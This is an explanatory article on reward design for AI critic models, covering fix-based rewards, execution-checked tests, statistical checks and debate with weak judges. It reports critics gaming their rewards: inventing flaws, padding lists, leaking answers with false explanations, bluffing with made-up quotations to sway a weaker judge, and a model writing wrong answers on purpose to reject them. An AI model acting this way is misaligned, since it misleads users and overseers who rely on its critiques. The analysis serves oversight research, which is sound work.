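Models that judge their own work often have the opposite problem. DeepSeek's proof-writing model tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate critic easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues made it write an analysis of its own proof. The analysis counted for 24% of its reward and the proof for 76%. A model that writes a worthless proof and correctly explains why earns 0.24, while one that claims the proof is right earns nothing. If it invents a fatal flaw in a sound proof, it loses the 0.24. Moshkov and colleagues dropped this part of the reward from their system but don't report a comparison with and without it.

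In ProofVerifier, Yang and colleagues found that early critics of other models' proofs also tended to accept them. These acceptances were much shorter than rejections, which have to explain a flaw. A common training method gives every response the same total weight, so each word of a short response gets more weight. This reinforced the short acceptances until the researchers changed the weighting.

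A verdict-only reward can correct a lenient critic. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained a small model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems and criticize its own work. After each reasoning step, the model writes a short comment and labels the step correct or incorrect. It first learned this from about 5,000 examples with critiques by GPT-5. During reinforcement learning, the researchers added a reward for labelling the final answer correctly, but nothing checked the earlier labels or the comments.

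Before reinforcement learning, the model called only 4% of its answers wrong, although 27% were. Afterwards it called 21% wrong, and 29% were. The new reward caused only part of this change, since a version trained only for correct answers and proper formatting called 11% of its answers wrong when 35% were. That version is also a fairer baseline than the original model, which often failed to produce a readable verdict. Compared with that version, the model trained with the new reward caught 43% of wrong answers instead of 21%, but accepted 90% of right answers instead of 96%.

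In the counts that Xu and colleagues published, about 74% of the answers the critic rejected were really wrong, with or without the new reward. The reward lowered the share of flagged steps that were really wrong from 57% to 49%, and raised the share of wrong steps that the critic caught from 32% to 57%. The reward for the final verdict therefore taught the critic to find more faulty steps, but about half of the steps it flagged were fine.

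That share of false alarms may be too low, because it relies on GPT-5-mini's labels of which steps were wrong. On one of the five test sets, a collection of 30 competition problems, Claude Opus 4.7 labeled only about half as many steps wrong (10% against 19%). By Claude's labels, only about 27% of the steps the critic flagged on that set were real errors.

Xu and colleagues argue that the critic did not exploit its reward, because it flagged roughly as many answers and steps as were wrong. For example, it flagged 23% of steps when 19% were wrong. But a critic can flag the right number of steps even if many of the steps it flags are correct. Xu and colleagues also tested only one small model in a single training run, so a larger critic might gain or lose precision under the same reward.

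## Does rewarding critiques by the fixes they lead to prevent invented problems?

Rewarding critiques by the fixes they lead to prevents some invented problems. The critic writes a critique, a fixer revises the answer after reading it, and a test suite or answer key checks the revision. An invented problem lowers the critic's reward only if it misleads the fixer into a wrong answer. If the fixer ignores the claim or makes a harmless change, the reward stays the same.

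Rewarding critiques by the fixes they lead to is appealing because nobody has to judge the critiques themselves. DeepSeek's meta-verifier learned from mathematicians' grades which criticisms were sound, but a fix-based reward needs only a way to check answers, which developers already have for many mathematics and programming problems.

### How the reward works

One argument for the reward is that critics can learn to judge solutions correctly without learning to give useful advice. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) first trained critics from Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, to imitate a stronger model's critiques, keeping only those with the right verdict. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a difficult American high-school math competition, the accuracy of the critic's verdicts rose from 52% to 81%. But when the original model revised its solutions using these critiques, its share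 of correct answers rose only from 14.4% to 15.0%. The critics often reached the right verdict through flawed reasoning, and their advice was vague or just restated the problem.

Tang and colleagues therefore added a reward for successful revisions. Their critic analyses a solution, gives a verdict and, if it finds the solution wrong, writes a comment for the solver. The solver then revises the solution eight times using that comment. The critic's reward is

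(1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0) + λ × (share of revisions that are correct)

The second part counts only when the critic rejects a wrong solution. With λ set to 1, the critic then earns 1.75 if its comment leads to six correct revisions and 1 if it leads to none. A correct verdict with a useless, made-up reason now earns less than a correct verdict with a helpful one.

Eight critiques of a solution with eight revisions each can take 64 revisions, so the researchers left the fix-based part of the reward off (λ = 0) for 600 steps and switched it on (λ = 1) for the last 300. The solver then got 21.2% of the AIME problems right after revision, compared with 19.6% when the critic was trained for equally long on verdicts alone. The fix-based part therefore accounts for 1.6 points of the 6.8-point gain over the unaided solver, and for 1.3 of 9.3 points and 2.1 of 9.9 points on the other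 two sets of problems. With a stronger starting model, switching on the fix-based part raised the result by 1.2 points on one set and slightly lowered it on the other two. The researchers had no equally long verdict-only run to compare with for that model.

Other systems have based the critic's reward on the revision alone. One is CTRL (Xie and colleagues, 2025), which trains critics of code. The critic first learns from example critiques, then goes through reinforcement learning, where it is rewarded when the fixer succeeds. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) re-ran this method on mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model. On MATH, a set of competition-style problems, the model answered 36.9% correctly alone, 44.2% with a critic trained only on examples, and 46.1% with the CTRL critic. The CTRL critic judged 69% of the answers correctly, compared with 67% for the critic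 trained only on examples. Xi and colleagues' own critic, which was also rewarded for its verdicts, judged 83% correctly, and the model answered 48.6% of the problems correctly with its help.

These results show that a fix-based reward can make critiques more useful to a fixer. They provide little evidence about whether it prevents invented problems, because none of these experiments counted the false claims in a critique.

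### One real bug and four invented ones

Suppose a program crashes on an empty list. A critique reports the crash and adds four invented problems: a variable that may be unset, a number that may grow too large, a missing lock and a wrong comparison. The fixer repairs the crash. It also sets the variable a second time, adds a size check and an unnecessary lock, and rewrites the comparison in an equivalent form. The program passes every test, so the critic gets full reward, as it would have for reporting only the crash. Under DeepSeek's rules for meta-verification, the four invented problems would have halved the critique's grade.

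The tests check the program as a whole and don't show which claim in the critique changed the result. They also miss harm they weren't written to detect, such as slower or less readable code.

Extra claims that change nothing earn no additional reward, so training doesn't directly encourage them. It just fails to remove them if the critic already has the habit. The incentive is stronger when the critic doesn't know what is wrong, because a longer list has a better chance of including the real bug. Suppose each claim has a 10% chance of naming the bug, and the fixer always repairs a bug that the critique names. Each false claim has a 5% chance of leading the fixer to break something else. The critic's average reward for n claims is then roughly

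(1 − 0.9ⁿ) × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹

The critic's reward is highest when it makes 11 claims, nearly all of them false. If false claims break the program 20% of the time, the reward is highest at four claims. The risk of damage does help, because a critic rewarded for naming a reference bug had no reason to stop guessing. But the length of the list depends on how easily false claims lead the fixer to break the program, not on how many flaws the program has.

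Fixers act on needless comments, as Wynter's coding agents did when they edited sound code. The reward depends on how many of these edits make a test fail, and a cautious fixer with good coding skills will cause few failures.

Developers could credit each claim separately by giving the fixer the critique with one claim left out and checking whether the result gets worse. If removing a claim changes nothing, the claim gets no reward. With five claims and eight revisions for each version of the critique, this takes 48 revisions instead of 8. None of the systems described here does this. Harmless invented problems would also get zero reward, so training would discourage them only if each claim carried at least a small penalty.

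### When the answer was already right

An answer that is already right has nothing to fix, so the designers of a reward have to decide what the critic earns for leaving it alone. Xi and colleagues compared three choices on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with a 3-billion-parameter model:

- The critic earns 1 if the revised answer is right and 0 otherwise.
- The critic earns 1 if the revision turns a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if nothing changes.
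- The critic earns 1 for a corrected answer, 0.2 for a right answer that stays right, and 0 if the revised answer is wrong.

With either of the first two rewards, the critic became too conservative. The fixer spoiled fewer right answers but didn't correct many more wrong ones. With the reward that gave only 0.2 for preserving a right answer, the critic became too aggressive, so the fixer corrected more answers but kept spoiling right ones. With all three rewards, the critic got better at judging either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at judging the other kind.

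The two rewards that produced timid critics differ only in that one subtracts 1 when the original answer was right. A critique can't change whether that answer was right, so both rewards rank any two critiques of the same answer identically.

The difference between timid and aggressive critics follows from how sure the critic has to be before criticism pays. Let G be what a critic gains by criticising a wrong answer instead of approving it, and L what it loses by criticising a right answer instead of approving it. Criticism pays on average when the probability that the answer is wrong is above

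L / (G + L)

Suppose that when the critic objects, the fixer corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 20% of right ones, and that it leaves approved answers unchanged. If the critic gets a reward of 1 for every right final answer, G is 0.3 and L is 0.2, so the threshold is 40%. If the reward for preserving a right answer is only 0.2, L falls to 0.04 and the threshold falls to about 12%.

The 3-billion-parameter model got about 66% of the GSM8K test problems right, so a critic that couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones would give every answer a 34% chance of being wrong. With a threshold of 40%, it should approve everything, and with a threshold of 12%, it should object to everything. This matches the directions Xi and colleagues observed. The 30% and 20% are made up for illustration, but for any fixer that sometimes spoils right answers, the reward that gives 0.2 for preserving them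 has the lower threshold.

In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write answers and criticise them. The model also revises the answers, but the revisions are used only to help score the critiques. The critic earns 0.7 for a right verdict, plus 0.7 times the share of correct revisions if it called the answer wrong, or 0.1 times that share if it called the answer right. The revision part of the reward doesn't depend on whether the answer needed correcting. If the critic wrongly rejects a right answer and all the revisions keep it, the critic still earns 0.7, almost as much as the 0.8 for approving it. The researchers report that adding the revision part improved the model's verdicts, but they don't say how often it rejected right answers before and after.

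Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCrit*, trained a critic for a model that decides whether a post with an image is sarcastic. Part of the critic's reward is 1 when its feedback leads the model to correct a wrong answer, −1 when it leads the model to spoil a right one, and 0 otherwise. The researchers chose 0 for feedback without visible improvement so that the critic wouldn't learn to make generic or unnecessary comments. But the critic would also get 0 for raising no objection, so this part of the reward doesn't discourage a needless comment that leaves the answer unchanged. Another part rewards the critic for scoring right answers high and wrong ones low, but the critic can give a right answer the top score and still complain about it in the text.

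*ReCrit* trains the model that receives criticism, using fixed templates that challenge the answer, ask for verification or approve it. Its reward weights could also be used to train a critic. They are 1 when a wrong answer becomes right, −1 when a right answer becomes wrong, 0.6 when a right answer stays right and −0.1 when a wrong answer stays wrong.

The table shows how likely an error has to be before criticizing an answer raises the critic's expected reward under each scheme. It assumes, as before, that the fixer corrects 30% of the wrong answers the critic objects to.

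| Reward | Fixer spoils 20% of right answers | Fixer never spoils a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 50% | 50% |
| 1 for a right final answer | 40% | any doubt |
| 1 for a correction, 0.2 for a preserved right answer | 12% | any doubt |
| Tang and colleagues, λ = 1 | 43% | 43% |
| Xi and colleagues, revision plus 0.2 for the verdict | 44% | 29% |
| Yang and colleagues, verdict plus revision | 21% | 10% |
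| Xu and colleagues, revision part only | 40% | any doubt |
| *ReCrit* weights applied to a critic | 49% | any doubt |

All of these rewards make the critic at least slightly more willing to object than a verdict-only reward does. The problem is worse in the right-hand column, where the fixer never gives up a right answer. There, a critic rewarded only for revisions should object whenever it has any doubt. The designs that keep a threshold for objecting in that column do so because they also reward the verdict.

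A fix-based reward therefore catches false alarms best when the fixer is easily misled. Xi and colleagues trained their fixer to follow critiques faithfully, which makes a misleading critique more likely to produce a wrong answer. Training such as ReCrit's makes a model harder to mislead. Averaged over three science benchmarks, its reward lowered the share of questions on which a 9-billion-parameter model abandoned a right answer from 2.7% to 1.7%. (The share rose to 4.6% with a separate module that settles the final answer, though corrections rose much more.) A model that keeps its right answers when challenged is better for users, but a critic trained with it would lose less reward for inventing problems.

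Xi and colleagues addressed this by training the critic in two stages. In the first, it was rewarded only for its verdict. In the second, it received a reward of 1 for a correct revision plus a smaller reward for the verdict, with a penalty for drifting far from the first-stage critic. The main text gives the verdict reward a weight of 0.2, but an appendix gives it 0.9. Removing both the verdict reward and the penalty from the second stage lowered the accuracy of the critic's verdicts on MATH from 82.8% to 77.7% and the share of correct revised answers from 48.6% to 47.3%.

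Penalising a critic in training for spoiling correct answers doesn't guarantee that it will avoid spoiling them on new material. Xu and colleagues trained their critic on Twitter posts. Revising after its feedback improved accuracy on both Twitter test sets but lowered it from 87.2% to 85.7% on 1,004 Reddit posts. Going by the published precision and recall, the revised Reddit answers caught about 9 more sarcastic posts but wrongly called about 24 more ordinary posts sarcastic.

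### When the fixer succeeds for another reason

A correct revision doesn't prove that the critique was correct, because the fixer may find the error on its own when it rereads its work. Suppose it corrects a wrong answer 25% of the time after a vague request to check everything, and 50% of the time after an accurate critique. If each critique is scored by a single revision, as Yang and colleagues did, the accurate critique gets the higher reward 37.5% of the time, the vague one gets it 12.5% of the time, and they tie the other half of the time. With eight revisions each, as Tang and colleagues used, the accurate critique gets the higher reward 79% of the time and the vague one 9%.

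The accurate critique wins on average in both cases, so luck slows training but doesn't push it in the wrong direction. More revisions don't fix a separate problem, which is that an invented flaw earns the same 25% as the vague request if it merely prompts the fixer to check its work again. The reward therefore gives a critic that can't find the real error no incentive to admit it.

Xi and colleagues provide some evidence on how often critiques get undeserved credit. They collected 600 critiques that had led the fixer from a wrong answer to a right one, then had GPT-4o grade them using the correct solutions. GPT-4o found that 96.2% had the right verdict and rated 93.3% as high quality. So about 23 of the 600 critiques had misjudged an answer that the fixer then corrected anyway, and about 40 were not rated high quality.

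This is reassuring about critiques of wrong answers, but the critic had also been trained on verdicts. The sample left out right answers, where false alarms occur. GPT-4o could also have rated a critique high quality overall even if it contained an invented claim.

The critic can also solve the problem itself and put the answer in its critique. If it works out that the result should be 56 but can't find the mistake, it can invent one and mention 56. The fixer then copies the number, and the critic gets full reward. The published Mirror-Critique example, which misstated a tournament condition but gave the correct answer, came close to this.

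Tang and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the critic in its prompt not to reveal any answer, and by screening its initial training examples for leaked solutions. But their reinforcement learning reward has no penalty for leaks, so a critic that started giving away answers would get a higher reward, at least on problems it could solve.

In some tasks the critic can hardly avoid giving the answer away. Sarcasm detection has only two possible answers, so telling the fixer that its answer is wrong also tells it the right one. The fixer can then correct its answer without using the critic's stated reasons. *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes ECHO, a system for agents that carry out tasks such as shopping on a website. The agent makes a fresh attempt in which it sees the task and the critique but not its earlier attempt. A critique with good instructions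 would earn the reward even if everything it said about the earlier attempt was false.

Whether this matters depends on what the critic is for. If developers only want better answers, a correct hint with a false explanation is enough. But a person who uses the critique to decide whether to trust an answer, or to learn from a mistake, ends up with a false belief about what went wrong. Giving the answer also stops working when the critic reviews a more capable model, because the critic's own answer will often be wrong.

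A further risk arises when the same model writes the answers and critiques them. When Yang and colleagues trained such a model only on its critiques, it seemed to learn to write wrong answers on purpose and reject them all, which made its verdicts correct. The researchers avoided this by preparing the answers in advance or by also rewarding the model for correct answers. A model that also revises its own answers could in principle plant errors that it can fix, though Yang and colleagues don't report this.

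### Longer outputs and longer lists of flaws

During reinforcement learning, the average output of Tang and colleagues' Qwen critic grew from about 500 tokens to about 3,500. Their other critic, which started from a model that already reasoned at length, grew from about 3,000 to 8,000. The researchers take this as a sign of more detailed critiques, but it could also mean the critics learned to pad.

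The figures count everything the critic writes, including its analysis, its verdict and its closing comment for the solver, and Tang and colleagues don't break them down. Most of the growth was probably in the analysis. The prompt asks the critic to work through the solution step by step and, if it is wrong, identify "the specific error". The solver sees only the comment, so complaints that appear only in the analysis couldn't influence the revisions. A long analysis can still help the critic reach the right verdict, which earns a reward in both phases of training.

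The growth can't be attributed to the fix-based part of the reward either. The critic received no reward for revisions during 600 of the 900 training steps, and the researchers don't report how long its outputs were when that phase ended.

A separate test, ProcessBench, gives some evidence that the critics weren't just finding fault more often. The critic reads mathematical solutions divided into steps and has to identify the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. The score combines success on flawed solutions with success on sound ones, so a critic that objects to everything does badly. The Qwen critic scored 68.0, up from 49.7 for the model it started from, and the other critic scored 77.1, up from 68.8.

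So the critics got better at locating errors without raising many false alarms on sound solutions. But a helper model extracted only one step number from each critique, the earliest step the critic had judged wrong, so invented problems in later steps wouldn't have changed the score. Tang and colleagues also didn't run this test on a critic trained on verdicts alone, so the improvement may have had little to do with revisions. To settle the question of length, researchers would have to count the claims in the closing comments before and after training and check how many were real.

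### Paying more for the last few points

As an agent gets better at its task, its mistakes become smaller and harder to find. Li and colleagues argue that a critic should then earn more for a small improvement to a nearly perfect attempt than for the same improvement to a poor one. In ECHO, an outside scorer rates each attempt, and the critic and the agent train side by side. If the score goes from s to s′, with 1 as the maximum, the critic's reward is

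ln((1 − s + η) / (1 − s′ + η))

where η is a small positive number that keeps the formula finite at a perfect score. With η at 0.05, chosen here as an example, an improvement from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.05, while an improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.41, about seven and a half times as much.

Whether this invites nitpicks depends on the scorer. If the score measures whether the agent did what it was asked, gaining the last few points requires fixing real problems. For example, if an agent bought the right shirt in the wrong size, a critic can be rewarded for pointing out the size but not for criticising the colour of the packaging.

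If the score comes from a model's judgment, a little polish may raise it from 0.90 to 0.95, and the critic would get a larger reward for that than for rescuing a bad answer. Xi and colleagues needed such a scorer when they tried their method on news summaries, which have no answer key, so they used a reward model to score each summary before and after revision. The trained critic raised the average score by 1.12 points, against 0.25 for an untrained one, and also became much better at predicting the scores. It had therefore learned what the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives higher scores to fuller summaries, the critic will be rewarded for complaining about omissions whether or not the missing detail matters.

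The formula also rewards pointless changes. Suppose an attempt scores 0.90 and a critique leads to an arbitrary change that is equally likely to raise the score to 0.95 or lower it to 0.85. With η again at 0.05, the critic gains 0.41 in the first case and loses 0.29 in the second, an average gain of 0.06 even though the average score stays the same. A reward equal to the plain difference in scores would average zero. Near the top of the scale, a critic could therefore get more reward by prompting changes than by leaving a good attempt alone.

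Li and colleagues did include some protection against invented problems. The critic receives the original score, so it can recognise an attempt that needs no changes. The penalty for undoing an improvement equals the reward for making it, so a fall from 0.95 back to 0.90 carries a penalty of 0.41. In the example, a drop from a perfect score to 0.95 would carry a penalty of 0.69. A harmless nitpick that leaves the score unchanged still carries no penalty.

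A 4-billion-parameter agent trained with ECHO averaged 77.9 across four sets of tasks, compared with 70.6 for one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. This shows that the system as a whole helped the agents, but not whether the critics' comments on nearly perfect attempts were useful.

### When the fixer is a person

A code-review model can be rewarded in a similar way, based on how developers respond to its comments. The model comments on a proposed change, and each comment counts as a success if the developer who wrote the code edits it in response. This reward covers problems that tests miss, such as confusing names or an awkward design, and developers can reject many false claims that an automatic fixer would act on.

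However, a comment can earn this reward just by being easy to accept. Suppose developers accept 80% of suggestions to rename a variable, because renaming takes a few seconds, but only 40% of warnings about a rare timing bug, because confirming one takes a day. If the critic gets a reward of 1 for each comment that leads to a change, a renaming suggestion earns twice as much on average as a warning that might prevent a serious failure, so training favors suggesting more names.

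Rewarding the share of comments that developers accept, instead of the number accepted, shortens the list but favours trivial comments even more. A critic with five renaming suggestions has an expected acceptance rate of 80%. Adding the warning about the timing bug lowers it to 73%, so the critic scores higher by omitting the warning.

Invented problems can also be rewarded. A critic might claim that a value could be missing when the rest of the program guarantees it never is. Adding a check takes one line, while proving that the check is unnecessary means reading the rest of the program, so a busy developer may just add it. The critic then earns the same reward as for a real bug, and the unnecessary check stays in the code. If the developer is a coding agent, its acceptance of the critique is even weaker evidence that the problem is real.

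The record of what developers did is also ambiguous. A developer may ignore a correct comment because a deadline is close, or make a change they had already planned. A critic trained on these records would learn about developers' schedules and habits as well as about flaws in their code. A person could sort the cases by hand, but the reward was supposed to avoid that slow checking.

Developers could weight accepted comments by importance. But a critic that rates its own comments has an incentive to exaggerate their importance, as did the people who labelled every report to curl as critical. The rating would have to come from the person who made the change, preferably after finding out what the change fixed.

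## Can each claim be checked before the critic is rewarded for it?

Developers can check some claims automatically, mainly claims about what a program does when it runs. If a critic reports that a function crashes on an empty list, developers can require a test that makes it crash before giving the reward. Testing each claim separately also avoids rewarding invented problems alongside a real one, which can happen when the reward depends on whether the critique leads to a fix. When no test can settle a claim, a judge has to weigh the critic's argument, and a critic trained to persuade a judge can learn to nitpick and bluff.

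### Why a failing test isn't enough

A test runs a program on some input and compares the result with an expected output. If the critic writes the test, it also chooses the expected output, so it can make a correct program fail by choosing a wrong output, including one based on a requirement it invented.

The remedy is to add a second condition, so that the test must fail on the program under review and also pass on a corrected version, called the reference fix. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, return nothing for an empty list and skip missing values. It crashes on empty lists and on missing values, but the reference fix repairs only the crash on empty lists, using a new helper function.

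| What the critic's test expects | Program | Reference fix | Meets both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing for an empty list | Fails | Passes | Yes |
| −3 as the largest of −3 and −1 | Fails | Fails | No |
| 5 as the largest of 2 and 5 | Passes | Passes | No |
| Missing values skipped | Fails | Fails | No |
| The new helper function to exist | Fails | Passes | Yes |

The second row shows an invented bug. The program and the fix both give the right answer for that input, so a test that fails on the program must expect a wrong answer, and it will fail on the fix too. A persuasive explanation from the critic can't change the result.

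The last two rows show where the double condition fails. The missing-values bug is real, but the critic gets no reward for it because the fix has the same bug. This could be common, since most of the wrong rejections that Shen and colleagues studied pointed at behaviour that the official fix shared. The helper-function test meets both conditions without showing any bug, because it only detects a detail of how one person repaired the program.

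### Training models to write the tests

In *ExecCritic*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write tests of this kind. Their test agent reads a bug report and the faulty codebase, then writes a test for the bug. It never sees the reference fix, which the researchers use only to compute the reward.

A test earns 0 if it misses either condition and at least 0.2 if it meets both. To earn more, it also has to sort up to eight other attempted fixes into right and wrong ones. The researchers average the share of right fixes that pass and the share of wrong fixes that fail. An average of at least 80% earns 0.5, and a perfect score earns 1. If none of the other right fixes adds the same helper, they all fail the helper-function test, so its average can't exceed 50% and it earns only 0.2.

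Training raised the share of the test agent's tests that failed on the faulty code and passed on the reference fix from 22% to 62%. A second model, the repair agent, uses these tests to revise its fixes. Without any tests, the untrained repair agent resolved 61.2% of the reported bugs. Tests from the untrained test agent lowered this to 57.3%, while tests from a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised it to 65.3%. A wrong test can therefore do more harm than no test, probably because a failing test looks like proof that the fix is wrong. With both agents trained, the system resolved 72.6%, compared with 68.3% for the trained repair agent alone. Some of that gain may come from the extra computing that testing and revising require.

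These results show that models can learn to support a claim with evidence. They don't show that a critic would stop inventing bugs, because the test agent always starts from a report of a real bug. The reward also favors guessing over silence, since an agent that never submits a valid test loses 0.2, while one that submits a wrong test gets 0. This makes sense when every program is known to be faulty, but a critic that reviews ordinary code also needs an incentive to report nothing. On sound code, no test can meet both conditions, because the program and the reference fix are the same. A reward for critics could therefore give 0 for silence and a small penalty for a test that fails on the reference.

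The reference fix is also unavailable when the agent is deployed. Tao and colleagues then give the agent up to five attempts and keep the first valid test that fails on the current code. If the code is correct, this rule would select tests with wrong expectations. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of expecting the wrong output, the agent will raise a false alarm 41% of the time. Training with the double condition can make wrong expectations rarer, but running a test won't reveal whether its expectation is wrong. The researchers let the repair agent submit a fix that still fails the test if it judges the test to be wrong.

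In *ATGen* (2025), the model sees a problem and a buggy program and writes an input with its expected output. It is rewarded for breaking the program only if that output is correct. This blocks invented bugs and would also reward finding a bug that a reference fix shares, but someone has to know the correct output. According to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), UTRL trains a test writer and a code writer against each other, rewarding the test writer for exposing faults and the code writer for passing the tests. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), another survey, adds that UTRL also rewards tests for being valid. Otherwise, the test writer could earn rewards by writing tests that no correct program passes.

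Another system, CURE, does not rely on known correct programs. *RM-RF* (2026) describes how its code writer and test writer learn from each other's results. Tao and colleagues explain the danger of relying on such agreement. If the model that writes a fix overlooks empty lists, it may also leave them out of its test, so the fix passes and the bug remains. Using separate models reduces this risk, but they can still share a misunderstanding. *RM-RF* saves time by predicting a test's results without running it. If these predictions were used to reward critics, a critic could learn to write tests that the predictor wrongly approves.

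### Turning a criticism into a statistical test

Scientists face a similar problem when they criticise a statistical model, a set of equations meant to describe how some data arose. Real data never match such a model exactly, so a critic can always point to a difference and needs to check whether it is larger than chance would produce.

*CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4 Turbo propose possible weaknesses of a statistical model and write each one as a short Python function that computes a single number from a data set. For example, if a model assumes that measurements follow a bell curve and the critic suspects that extreme values are more common than that, the function might measure how heavy the tails of the distribution are. CriticAL generates many artificial data sets from the model, then applies the function to each of them and to the real data. If only 1 in 1,000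 artificial data sets gives a number as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.001 and the model probably does miss something.

A critic that proposes many weaknesses will sometimes succeed by luck. If a sound model is put through 24 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 71%. CriticAL therefore applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 24 tests, each p-value has to be below about 0.002 instead of 0.05. This resembles a penalty for long lists, since each extra claim makes the threshold stricter for all the others.

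The researchers measured false alarms by giving CriticAL data and samples from the model that had produced the data. They also paired data with a deliberately inadequate model, such as a bell curve for data with heavy tails. They used three kinds of data, with twenty fresh copies of each pairing. The share of sound models that CriticAL flagged closely followed the error rate they had chosen. At every false-alarm rate, it also found more of the real weaknesses than a standard check of the mean and variance.

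The low false-alarm rate comes mostly from the statistics and doesn't depend on the critic's judgment, because foolish suggestions fail the statistical test too. In a separate experiment, the researchers invented a data set in which radon levels in houses depended on uranium and on the floor where radon was measured. They added two irrelevant columns, county and soil, and gave the critics a model that left out the floor. An ordinary language-model critic gave generic advice, which often led a second model to add every available column. CriticAL made twenty criticisms and kept five, four of which correctly pointed to the floor. The fifth correctly noted that the model got the range of radon values wrong but didn't say why, and the second model responded by adding columns indiscriminately.

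A criticism can pass a test of statistical significance and still be a nitpick, because with enough data even a trivial simplification produces a tiny p-value.

CriticAL filters the output of an untrained critic, and nobody has shown what would happen if its p-values were used as a training reward. The critic sees a description of the data and the model's equations, but not the data or the model's predictions, and training would probably have to keep it that way. A critic that saw them first might notice a chance oddity and write a function to match it, and the p-value would then mean little. But hiding the data can also make the critic miss real problems. On one data set, it missed that the model could predict negative values for a quantity that is never negative.

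### A judge who hears the critic and the author

When no program can check a claim, developers can ask a judge to weigh the critic's argument against the answer, a method researchers call debate. If the judge is a weaker model than the critic, this also tests whether people could supervise systems more capable than themselves.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied a form of it in which the critic may take either side. One model, the proposer, writes a solution. The critic then agrees or disagrees and gives reasons, both argue their case, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. For comparison, the judge also heard the proposer argue alone. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, all with answers that a computer can check.

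The critic helped in three of the five pairings of debater and judge. In those, the judge accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often than with the proposer alone, and rejected right answers about as often. When the critics made mistakes, they mostly approved wrong answers, especially on the puzzles, and seldom objected to right ones.

In the other two pairings, the critic made no measurable difference. Those critics were no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges often stopped checking the answers themselves. The researchers reviewed correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but in only 16% to 31% with one, when it instead summarized the critic's objection as if it were testimony. The three successful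 judges kept checking in at least 91% of cases.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky and colleagues added mathematics problems and examined what happens when the critic is wrong. For the strongest Qwen pairing, one of the three successes, the judge's success rate was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. They suspect that the judge was largely accepting the critic's view without checking it, despite instructions to verify the solution itself. Critics probably make more mistakes on harder questions, which would also lower the judge's score, so the gap probably overstates the critic's influence. It still suggests that a judge that usually checks can accept a bad objection.

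None of these critics had been trained on the judge's verdicts, so they had not been rewarded for misleading the judge. The study therefore shows only what a judge can do with comments from critics like these. A critic trained on the verdicts would be rewarded whenever the judge accepted an invented flaw.

### Training a critic to win

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained one Gemini model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. A smaller Gemini model judges each solution by voting eight times on whether its final answer is correct. The solver's reward is the share of votes that the answer is correct, and the critic's reward is the share that it is incorrect.

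The critic's usual prompt described it as an "Honest Broker" that should confirm correct solutions, ignore minor issues, and avoid misleading the judge. In one training run, the prompt instead told the critic to present the strongest evidence against the solution and never suggest that it was correct. Both critics often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end.

Suppose the solution is right and the judge would give it all eight votes. A critic that confirms it earns 0. A critic that quibbles earns 0.25 if it changes two votes and 0 if it changes none. The prompt allows the critic to agree, but objecting never earns less than agreeing, so the critic has no reason to hold back even a weak objection.

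The trained critic relied on two kinds of objection. It pointed out steps the author really had skipped, which the judge found convincing, and it complained about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether the numbers should be real or complex. The complaints about ambiguity occasionally won some of the votes but rarely a majority.

The critic invented more when the judge was weaker. The researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic then mostly bluffed, making up quotations from the solution or claiming that the author had misread the question, often in bold or capital letters, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the author reply to the critique made the verdicts more reliable, but the critic still bluffed, and the author's replies also became louder and more accusatory. Elasky and colleagues had found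 that such replies added almost nothing, but their critics had not been trained in a way that would teach them to bluff.

In early experiments without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate because the judge favoured long text. The researchers then penalized critiques that went over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. This kept the critic from dominating, but it left less room to explain a subtle error.

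Kenton and colleagues still count the method as a success, because their main aim was to train a better author. The author's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at about 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% when it trained against the judge alone and 77.3% when it was rewarded directly for correct answers. The critic also kept the author's accuracy from declining, as it did without a critic once the author learned to fool the judge. Some nitpicking may be acceptable to developers who plan to discard the critic, but not if they want to show its critiques to people.

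The evidence about the critic is weaker than the evidence about the author. The researchers read transcripts, partly with automated help, and described what they saw, but they didn't report how often the critic invented a flaw before and after training. They do cite a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems, in which the author also improved while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques.

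### Does freedom to agree help?

Some debate experiments assign debaters their sides in advance. The instructions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) give each AI debater one of two opposing statements and forbid it to concede, so a debater given a false statement has to defend it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became more accurate after the debaters had trained to win. According to Kenton and colleagues, that experiment made debaters argue for the wrong answer half the time. Hearing a trained debater on each side may help a judge, but assigning sides this way also gives every debater practice at making false claims sound true.

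A critic that is free to agree avoids inventing problems only if agreeing with a right answer earns at least as much as objecting to it. Elasky and colleagues outline such a reward for future training in a reply to a comment on their post. When the two sides disagree, one gains and the other loses. When they agree, both get nothing if they are right and lose if they are wrong.

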